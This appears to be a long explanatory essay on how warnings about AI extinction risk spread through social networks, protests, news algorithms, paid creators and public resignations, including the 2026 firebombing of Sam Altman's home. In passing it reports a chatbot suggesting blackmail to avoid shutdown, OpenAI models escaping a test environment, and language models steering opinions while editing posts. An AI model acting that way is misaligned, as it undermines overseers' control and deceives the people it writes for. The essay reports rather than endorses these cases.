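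Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev work together at an AI company, while Eli, Fay, Gus and Hana work for a senator. Everyone talks to everyone in their own office. Ana and Ben believe that AI could cause human extinction, and each of the others will believe it once two people they know do. Cleo and Dev soon hear it from both Ana and Ben and are convinced. What happens in the senator's office depends on the links between the two:

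| Links between the offices | Who hears a rumour | Who adopts the view |
|---|---|---|
| Dev–Eli | Everyone | Nobody at the senator's office |
| Dev–Eli and Cleo–Eli | Everyone | Eli only |
| Dev–Eli, Cleo–Eli and Dev–Fay | Everyone | Everyone |

With one link, Eli hears the view only from Dev. With two links, Eli is convinced, but his colleagues hear it only from him. With three, Fay hears it from Eli and Dev, and then Gus and Hana hear it from Eli and Fay. Centola and Macy call such a set of links a wide bridge. If people need *a* sources to be convinced, a bridge needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links, which is three links for two sources, six for three and ten for four.

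Now suppose the company still has three links to the outside, but they lead to three different senators' offices. A rumour would reach three times as many people as before, but the view would persuade nobody, because one person in each office would hear it from only one source. This is why a long tie, a single link between people who have no friends in common, is good at spreading news but may be poor at spreading a controversial belief.

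Ties within each office also help the view spread. Cleo was convinced because she knew both Ana and Ben. If she had known only Ana, and Dev only Ben, the view would not have spread beyond the two people who started with it.

Centola and Macy also simulated 40,000 people with eight contacts each, all of them neighbours at first. Replacing a few of these local links with random ones made simple contagions spread much faster. Contagions that needed two sources spread no faster at first, then sped up as more links were replaced, but stopped spreading altogether once too many local links had gone.

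### When one contact is sometimes enough

This rule is too strict. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) note that in studies of real behaviour, a substantial share of people adopt something after contact with a single adopter, so they allowed people in their model to do so occasionally. In a simulation with 1,000 people, long ties became the faster route once the chance of adopting from one source exceeded 0.74% per round.

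The first row of the table shows how. Suppose Dev alone has a 2% chance each week of convincing Eli. On average, this takes 50 weeks. Eli then has a 2% chance per week of convincing each of Fay, Gus and Hana, and on average the first of them is convinced after another 17 weeks. The other two then know two believers. So the view does eventually spread through the single link, provided Dev and Eli keep bringing it up for well over a year.

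*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) compared tightly clustered networks with random ones over a range of probabilities that one or several sources would persuade someone. Clustered links reinforce a message but reach fewer people than random links. Even under the conditions that suited clustering best, clustered networks did better by a margin of 5% in only 22% of cases. Clustering helped most when one source almost never persuaded anyone and several sources almost always did. It helped less the longer people went on influencing others.

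Under these models, an advocate's best strategy depends on how believable the message is on its own. If one good conversation sometimes changes a mind, it makes sense to keep talking to as many different groups as possible. If the claim sounds absurd coming from one person, it is better to send several people to the same group. Extreme claims about severity or certainty are more likely to need several sources. None of these researchers tested warnings about AI, so nobody knows how often one source is enough for such warnings.

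### From a small community to its unlikely allies

For years, most people who feared extinction from AI belonged to a small community, and many knew one another through organisations such as MIRI and forums such as LessWrong. Members of such a community get plenty of reinforcement even if they live far apart. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that wide bridges can span long distances, and that overlapping friendships on social media can provide the repeated confirmation that people once got mainly from neighbours.

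The view has since spread well beyond it. By 2023 the view had reached the company heads who signed the Statement on AI Risk, and by 2025 it had reached Steve Bannon and the elected official at Soares's dinner. In July 2026 employees of AI companies issued an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

Of these steps, the employees' letter looks most like a complex contagion. Signing a public letter about one's own industry can be risky, and each colleague who signs makes it less risky. Colleagues also share many contacts, so someone hesitating to sign may know several people who already have. If this reinforcement mattered, signatures should have come in bunches, with whole teams signing soon after their first few members.

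But clusters of signatures would not prove that employees persuaded one another. People who worry about AI often choose to work on AI safety, so members of a team may have been worried before they joined. News that reaches everyone on the same day can also make many people sign at once. And a signature shows what someone is prepared to say in public. Employees who had privately agreed for years might sign once it felt safe, in which case the letter did more to make people speak openly than to change their minds.

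Politicians and unlikely allies are harder to fit into this picture. A senator's aide might hear the warning from a constituent, a scientist and a former employee of an AI company, which makes a wide bridge. Bannon may be a much narrower one, because a listener who trusts him but knows nobody else who takes the danger seriously has only one source and, on Centola and Macy's account, would wait for a second. The appeal to 80,000 artists that brought PauseAI no response also fits their theory, since it came only from the organisers of the Facebook group, but a lack of interest among the artists would explain the result equally well.

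The close ties that help a dense community agree also make its agreement less persuasive to outsiders. Hearing a claim from several people makes it more credible because they seem to be independent sources. If an aide discovers that the scientist, the constituent and the former employee all got their estimates from the same few blog posts, the three start to look like a single source.

No study seems to have traced how concern about extinction from AI spread from person to person. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people in the public, Congress or the AI companies are committed to this view in the sense these models use. It is also unclear how many separate sources convinced those who changed their minds, or whether those who stated the view most starkly spread it most successfully. Asking converts now may not settle these questions. *Minority Influence* (2022) describes "social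 cryptomnesia", in which a majority takes up a minority's idea and forgets where it came from, so an engineer who signed the letter may sincerely remember reaching the view alone.

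## What radical demands and tactics do to moderate advocates

A committed minority can also change how people see other groups that share its cause. When members of StopAI chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters in 2025, some people who saw the news may have formed a better opinion of organisations that only want outside auditors to inspect AI companies. Others may have decided that everyone who worries about AI is a crank.

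A radical flank effect occurs when the more radical advocates of a cause change how much support its moderate advocates receive. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984, after finding that moderate Black organisations in the United States received more money as radical ones emerged. Historical evidence of this kind cannot show whether the radical tactics or the moderates' gains came first, because a group may turn to radical tactics when it sees a moderate rival gaining support.

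Advocates can be radical in their demands, as when MIRI calls for a ban, or in their tactics, as when StopAI chained doors shut. Groups often combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which one affects moderate advocates.

### Experiments with a radical neighbour

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied demands and tactics separately in two online experiments. Participants read about one group, whose description varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same.

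The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The group whose description varied wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked offices, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

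The table shows average support for the moderate group, depending on what the other group was like.

| Experiment | What varied in the other group | Other group moderate | Other group radical | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (1–7) | Tactics | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.24 |
| | Demands | 5.11 | 5.15 | +0.04 |
| Climate (0–100) | Tactics | 69.31 | 73.15 | +3.84 |
| | Demands | 70.98 | 71.50 | +0.52 |

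Radical tactics helped the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. In the climate experiment, they also made people more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events. But the group that used the tactics lost support. Support for the animal rights group fell by 0.95 points when it turned to blockades and blood, four times as much as the moderate group gained.

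Radical demands also reduced support for the group making them, but had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. A small effect is still possible, since the climate estimate has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand led people to identify somewhat more with the moderate group, but this did not happen in the climate experiment.

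The likely explanation is contrast. A pharmacist who reads about an organisation that wants auditors inside AI companies might find the proposal meddlesome. If she has just read about people throwing stones at engineers' cars, the same organisation may seem sensible, and she may feel that its members are like her. Consistent with this explanation, participants who had read about radical tactics rated the moderate group's own tactics as less radical, identified with the group more and supported it more. But Simpson and colleagues only measured these perceptions, and some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it.

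The pharmacist could also lump the two groups together and think worse of both, which psychologists call assimilation. The experiments made this less likely because participants read the two descriptions in quick succession. With a longer gap, they might have remembered only that animal rights activists throw blood. The experiments also always paired the moderate group with another group, either radical or moderate, so they do not show that the moderate group did better than it would have alone.

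Later experiments had less consistent results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had 485 people read invented newspaper articles about a campaign against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and 455 read invented articles about a movement against fracking in the United States. A radical group raised support for the moderates in the British case, but in the American case its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

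### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In the week of 7 November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to block traffic. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew of the plan in advance and had the polling firm YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November. YouGov began surveying the same people again on 14 November, and 1,415 responded. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2024.

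In the survey, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, an environmental organisation with more moderate methods, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise alone is weak evidence that the protest had an effect, because a United Nations climate summit opened on 6 November and was also in the news. But the researchers also found that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. A one-point rise in awareness went with a 0.09-point rise in support. If there were no real link, one this strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

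If the protest caused this, the effect was small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and 0.21 × 0.09 is about 0.02, roughly a third of the 0.06 rise in average support. People who followed climate news closely that fortnight may also have heard more about both the blockade and the summit. Social Change Lab replies that such people should then have become more supportive of climate policies too, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with that change. The reply is reasonable, but asking about both organisations in the same survey may have created some of the contrast. Social Change Lab had also done polling for Just Stop Oil earlier in the year, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

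People who knew more about Just Stop Oil were slightly less supportive of climate policies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Opposite trends in two groups may have offset each other. Among people who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies less, while the opposite was true among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth. Changes over the fortnight followed a similar pattern but were not statistically significant.

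### What extreme protest does to the protesters' own movement

Two of the three researchers behind the animal rights and climate experiments had earlier published results much less encouraging for radicals. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. People who read about extreme protest, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, supported the movement less than people who read about milder protest. In five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. They saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection with the protesters and identified with them less.

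Protesters who used extreme tactics lost support even among people who sympathized with their cause. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and that liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who delayed cars carrying his supporters. Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, 114 were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and respondents generally believed that doing so would win public support.

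These results are compatible with a positive radical flank effect, which concerns people's opinion of a different, more moderate organisation. The pharmacist can dislike the people who block a road and think better of the people who hand out petitions as a result. Simpson and colleagues found both changes in the same experiment.

Findings disagree more on whether extreme protest hurts the cause itself. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that it reduced support for the cause, whereas Simpson and colleagues found no such loss. Perhaps people who have heard of only one group judge the whole cause by it, while people who also know of a moderate group can reject the radical tactics and still support the cause. But that does not explain the results of a 2025 study by Nylund and colleagues, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They showed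 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain descriptions of protests that ranged from a rally with placards to a blockade with spray paint. The extreme protests turned people against the activists, but they found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement or the case for climate action. Radical tactics therefore probably hurt whoever uses them, but it is much less certain that they damage the cause.

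### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 in the morning on 10 April 2026, according to the police, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. This was a far more radical tactic than a locked door. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the suspect is also accused of trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters with a chair.

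He appears to have feared human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes his essay "A Eulogy for Man", which warned that AI would wipe out humanity and praised the warrior willing to kill for ideas. The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports that he was carrying a document on existential risk from AI, along with the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. His lawyer and parents say he was having a severe mental health crisis.

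He had some contact with protest groups. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause through petitions and public education, said he had joined its open Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and received a moderator's warning for one of them, but had no other involvement. StopAI said he had once asked about violence on its online forum. Both groups condemned the attack.

Two nights later, police arrested two people after reports of gunfire near the house. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) counted this as a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI said the incident was unrelated to him.

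### The dispute over who was to blame

In a blog post, Altman at first connected the firebombing with a critical magazine profile of himself that he called "incendiary". The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he soon took the word back. He also used the post to ask people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", though Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) notes that he called the public's fear of AI justified. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, went further and argued that irresponsible criticism of AI has real-world consequences.

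The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a hostile commentary, blames the attack directly on the extinction warnings. It argues that many people who give these warnings judge actions by their consequences, so if they really expect everyone to die and petitions fail, they have no principled reason to stop at petitions. It acknowledges that prominent figures condemned the attack and seem to have meant it, but claims that none of them has answered this argument.

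In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers the argument that the danger from AI justifies violence. He thinks AI will probably kill all humans, but he holds that violence doesn't work and would be wrong even if it did. The claim that violence doesn't work is enough to defeat the argument on its own terms, because someone who judges actions by their consequences has no reason to throw a firebomb that slows no company and discredits everyone who wants to slow them down. The claim that violence would be wrong anyway answers anyone who thinks they have found a case where it would work.

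Mowshowitz also noted that threats against public figures in both American parties had risen for years, which AI cannot explain. But he conceded that it will get harder to tell people how bad the situation is without encouraging some to make threats. PauseAI thought silence was the greater danger, because people with no peaceful way to act on their fears may act alone. Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, called the violence terrible but objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and telling them not to speak.

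The suspect's essays make it plausible that extinction warnings influenced him. But one man's case cannot show how much such warnings raise the risk of violence, because a great many people have read them without attacking anyone, and he might otherwise have found another cause. Even if he did act on a warning, that would not make the warning false or exaggerated.

People on both sides argued from the suspect's writings and from reactions online, where Duffy found users who called the attack "justified". Those comments come only from people who chose to post, so they don't show what the public as a whole thinks. It is still unclear whether the attack changed support for AI rules or for the groups that want them. Social Change Lab could measure opinion just before the motorway protest because it knew the date. Pollsters did not know the attack was coming, and any change in opinion since a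 poll taken weeks earlier would also reflect other AI news in between.

### When the climate results would apply to AI

MIRI, PauseAI and StopAI want AI development to halt, at least for a time, while other advocates ask for independent audits or incident reports. Several conditions determine whether the groups seeking a halt help the more moderate advocates, as Just Stop Oil may have helped Friends of the Earth.

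For radical AI-risk groups to increase support for moderate ones, the two would have to differ in tactics, but they mostly differ in demands. MIRI's call for a ban and PauseAI's petitions correspond to the peaceful group with a radical demand, which did not measurably increase support for the moderate group. In the 1983 experiment by Fink and others, an extreme message did help a later moderate one, but they tested belief in claims, not support for groups.

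StopAI's blockade is a closer match to the tactics that produced the effect. The firebombing's effect is harder to predict because it was worse than anything in the climate experiment, where protesters threw stones at cars. It could strengthen both the contrast with peaceful advocates and the disgust. The suspect also acted alone, so people may see him more as someone acting on PauseAI's message than as a rival with different methods.

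The public would also need to tell the groups apart. After the motorway protest, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Social Change Lab suspects that the effect works best in large movements whose factions are easy to distinguish. Opposition to AI is newer, and even reporters can confuse its groups. The Decoder first described the suspect as a likely follower of PauseAI and then added the group's denial. The groups may not need to be well known, since participants in the experiments had presumably never heard of the ones they read about. But they read clear descriptions of both groups, one right after the other. A voter who hears about a firebomb in April and an audit bill in September doesn't get clear descriptions side by side, and Simpson and colleagues think a longer gap makes assimilation more likely.

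Simpson and colleagues also expect moderates to gain more support if they publicly distance themselves from radicals, and to gain less, or even lose support, if opponents persuade the public that the two are the same. They tested neither idea, but both kinds of effort followed the April attack. AI safety groups disowned it within days. The Dossier put the Statement on AI Risk in the same movement as the attacker, although Altman himself had signed it. In September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by Donald Trump's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Amodei's company builds the systems StopAI wants to stop, so if the public can be persuaded that he is a doomer, a group that asks for audits cannot count on looking moderate compared with radicals.

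Finally, popularity is only useful to an audit group if it helps get audits adopted. In Britain, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil grew more supportive of Friends of the Earth but not of climate policies. StopAI's blockades might likewise bring an audit group new members and donations without making more voters want audits. The group could spend the donations on lobbying, but it would still have to persuade voters itself.

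## How news and social media select among warnings

Participants in an experiment read the warning a researcher gives them, but most people hear about AI through what editors, ranking algorithms and other users pass on. That selection may not be typical of what the people who issue warnings say.

Suppose researchers publish 100 warnings, 90 calm and 10 alarming, and people share each alarming warning five times as often as each calm one. Alarming warnings then make up 10% of what the researchers wrote but about 36% of what the public sees. A reader could easily conclude that the field is far more alarmed than it is.

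Reach also affects which message does better. A calm article that wins over 4% of its readers and reaches 10,000 people gains 400 supporters. An alarming one that wins over only 2% but reaches 50,000 gains 1,000. But if the alarming article also turns 3% of its readers against the cause, it creates 1,500 opponents. An advocate needs to know both the percentages and the reach, and most studies measure only one of them.

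### Which headlines people click

Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, with nearly 54,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard word list to count negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful". Because each test covered a single story, differences in subject cannot explain the results.

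In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These effects are small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so if 100,000 people saw a headline, one more negative word would add about 32 clicks to the usual 1,390. But Upworthy's editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story before choosing which to test, and editors who keep picking the headline with the most clicks will gradually publish more negative ones.

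Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, though Robertson and colleagues had expected them to attract clicks too. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share because, unlike reading, sharing is public. The climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues fits this, since its gloomy message raised people's willingness to share more than any other intervention. A frightening headline about AI might therefore spread well among people who are already worried but attract few new readers. This is a guess, because counting words is a crude way to measure emotion and the headlines studied are more than ten years old.

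### What ranking algorithms promote

Social media companies rank posts partly by predicting which ones a user will react to. In early 2023, Twitter's algorithm estimated, among other things, how likely a user was to reply to a post, repost it or spend two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied how this affected the feeds of 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

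The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent posts, in standard deviations.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the posts | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in the posts | +0.23 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

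The algorithm favoured angry posts about twice as strongly as anxious ones. If the same holds for posts about AI, a warning that blames a company will spread further than one that only describes a danger. But people can react to a post without welcoming it. Users valued the political posts that the algorithm chose less than the ones they would have seen otherwise (last row), so campaigners who judge a message by its reach may overestimate how well it was received.

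Twitter has since become X and changed its algorithm, but a later audit had similar results. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the US election of November 2024. AI agents controlled the accounts, each with an invented personality and political outlook that guided what it liked and whom it followed. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the algorithmic one. For posts that set social or political groups against each other, the shares were 14% and about 18.5%. Left-leaning accounts saw 80% more toxic content in the algorithmic feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no clear increase. AI agents may not behave like real users, but Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern among real people.

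### Whether attention becomes belief

Seeing many angry posts about AI may not change a person's opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

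About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The algorithm promoted conservative content, which probably explains why their views shifted in that direction. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

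Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following on the chronological feed. Similarly, an undecided person who starts following a few accounts that warn about AI, or that mock such warnings, might keep seeing their posts long after the news story that prompted the follow.

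Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that substantially reduced how much Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources, and concludes that those sources were not polarising users. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on polarisation, so the two results are compatible. Feeds may shift opinions on particular current questions more easily than they shift party loyalty. For someone undecided, AI risk is probably closer to a current question, but neither experiment measured opinions about it.

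### Stories about benefits and stories about dangers

Editors also choose how to present a story. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) had a nationally representative sample of Americans read about AI as either a form of social progress or a "Pandora's box". Readers of the progress version were more supportive of AI. The researchers also varied the pictures, showing virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, but this made no difference. Illustrating an article on AI with a killer robot may therefore do less harm than critics suppose. However, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may be harder to sway with a paragraph of text.

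In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for technology that uses AI.

In Roniger's experiment, by contrast, a hopeful article increased support for regulation. Her article was hopeful about efforts to control AI's dangers, while the messages Brodeur and colleagues used were hopeful about AI itself. Her readers became more confident that regulation would work, whereas someone who hears that AI will help the environment has less reason to want rules. Advocates who want to sound hopeful should make clear whether they are hopeful about AI or about controlling its dangers.

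Outside experiments, people choose their own news. In a panel survey, Brewer and others found that people who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as progress and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. Following technology news also predicted later changes in support for AI. People who follow this news may differ from others in many ways, so the survey does not show that the news caused the changes.

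### Paying creators to warn people

Campaigners whose warnings editors and algorithms don't pick up can pay someone who already has an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how ControlAI, a British nonprofit, did this. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

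ControlAI paid to reach people who were going to watch anyway, so the views are weak evidence of how appealing its message is. To judge whether the money was well spent, ControlAI would need to know how many viewers became more worried, supported a law or contacted a politician, and what each of those changes cost.

One of the collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title combines the most severe threat to the viewer, death, with the promise of an action that takes seconds. This follows half of Witte's advice on efficacy, because anyone has time for such a short action. The video would still have to convince viewers that the action works.

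Other organisations have similar programmes. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its digital media accelerator and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators on the condition that 60% of their content during that time was about AI's effects on society, which could include extinction or lost jobs. One of the fellows, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and work, and about 70% of her audience are women. She might reach people who never hear from the AI safety community, though her message differs from the one many of its members care about most.

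Creators also have their own views. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow content, says he leans towards thinking it silly to expect AI to kill us, although he takes the concern seriously. His viewers may find a warning from him more credible because of his doubts, or they may come to share those doubts.

Success can also push creators towards more severe claims. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then found a detail in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to receive 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Unlike Upworthy, Spartz did not show the two titles to people at random, so other factors may have contributed to the increase.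 Still, a creator who repeatedly gets more viewers by choosing the stronger word may eventually choose one that the evidence doesn't support.

### The industry's reply and the marketing charge

The AI industry also pays for messages through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has started his own super PAC, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative view of AI.

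These accusations resemble an older charge that companies' warnings are marketing. The *Nature* editors suggested in 2023 that warnings draw investment. Warnings could also lead to strict safety rules that burden smaller competitors more than the company that called for them. And they let a company present itself as the responsible one, as Anthropic's founders did when they promised to take more care than their rivals. Critics are right that Anthropic has financial ties to the AI safety movement, since its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors.

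A speaker who profits from a claim can still be telling the truth. Sunscreen manufacturers benefit when people worry about skin cancer, and sunlight does cause skin cancer. A financial interest is a good reason to look for confirmation from people who don't share it. For AI risk, these people include scientists with no stake in any of the companies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, denies that safety advocates warn about AI to help the companies building it. But he thinks many are too close to those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. His complaint suggests that checking which rules a company's leaders support is more practical than guessing at their motives. Listeners have reason to be suspicious of a chief executive who warns of extinction but opposes every rule that would slow the company down, and less reason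 if the executive supports such rules.

The charge that executives' warnings are marketing may affect audiences even where it is wrong. In the Engagious focus groups of July 2026, liberals found executives' warnings about AI fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The focus groups cannot show whether conservatives suspected marketing or disliked the executives for another reason. To find out, researchers could attribute the same warning to a chief executive, a former employee or an independent scientist, and tell only some participants how the speaker might profit from it.

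### Why Jacob Coxon's warning spread

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X in September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. His warning that AI could kill everyone was extreme in severity and accusing in tone, but by using the word "could", he did not claim that this was certain.

In the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the post received more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two more Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. These statements make the marketing charge less plausible,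 since few companies would advertise that they lack such a plan.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier argued that AI regulation would help China, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

People with similar or better credentials had issued similar warnings before. The table compares Coxon's with three of them.

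| Warning | Views on X | Public opposition to data centres | After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Hardly tracked | No |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Just becoming a majority | No |
| Open letter by over 1,100 AI company employees, July 2026 | Not reported | Majority | Yes |
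| Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | Majority | Yes |

Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, most people were amazed by ChatGPT and had no complaint against the industry. Hinton had to persuade them with his argument alone. By September 2026, most Americans opposed the rapid construction of data centres, often because they feared higher electricity bills, and many were ready to believe the worst of AI companies.

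The timing only partly supports this. Sharma resigned as opinion was turning against data centres, yet his warning that "the world is in peril" received far fewer views than Leike's had in 2024. Lichtenberg could reply that opinion had only just begun to turn. The employees' letter is harder for him to explain. By July the grievance about data centres was well established, and the signatories included founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, but by his own account the letter did not produce a political reaction like the one to Coxon. So the grievance may have helped, but it was not enough to produce such a reaction.

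Perhaps the escape in July made loss of control seem realistic. That would explain why Coxon did better than Leike and Sharma, but not why he did better than the letter, which also came after the escape. His warning differed from the letter in form. He was one person giving up a job and blaming named companies, whereas the signatories jointly asked the government to support tools for pacing AI development. People respond more strongly to stories about individuals, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured anger. But Sharma also gave up his job and used severe language, so form cannot fully explain the difference either. A combination of a receptive public, a recent incident and an angry personal story fits all four cases. With only four cases, though, an explanation with three factors could fit almost any pattern.

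Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, a cascade. When people see that many others have endorsed a claim, they may reasonably assume that those people know something and endorse it too, even if the earlier endorsers were also following others. A post that gets an early push, perhaps because a large account shares it at a busy hour, can spread far more widely than an equally good one that doesn't. Lichtenberg notes that the economists' version of this idea applies to true claims as well as false ones, so 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right or wrong.

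Researchers could test these explanations because they predict different things. If the grievance mattered, people in counties with disputes over data centres should have shared the post more than people in similar counties without them. If July's escape mattered, people who shared the post should be unusually likely to have heard of that incident. If luck mattered most, much of the post's later growth should trace back to a few large accounts that shared it in the first hours, and similar posts without such help should have stayed small.

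View counts also overstate how many people read a post, because one person can view it several times and many people scroll past without reading. Lichtenberg at one point treats the 100 million views as if they were 100 million accounts showing that the public had become more open to the idea. Views from 2024 and 2026 may also not be comparable, because the algorithm and the user base may have changed.

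Jones (2024) built an automated survey that asks American adults every day about their support for further AI development, which could in principle show whether opinion changed after the post. By the end of May 2026 it had collected 8,551 responses over 766 days, or about 11 a day. A week's sample would therefore have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so only a very large reaction to Coxon would be detectable. Hinton's resignation remained a reference point for years, which a count of its first week's audience would not have captured.

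### When AI tools rewrite people's opinions

Users also alter warnings when they ask an AI model to polish a post before publishing it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models edit posts or draft new ones from people's arguments on 13 disputed topics, telling the models to keep the original meaning. The models still tended to push the text in one direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

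The researchers then used an opinion-dynamics model to work out what such edits could do to a whole population. In each round, a person's view becomes a weighted average of their original view and what their contacts appear to think:

new view = *λ* × original view + (1 − *λ*) × average of contacts' edited views

Here *λ* is the person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the AI tool turns a view *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the position it pulls towards and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull.

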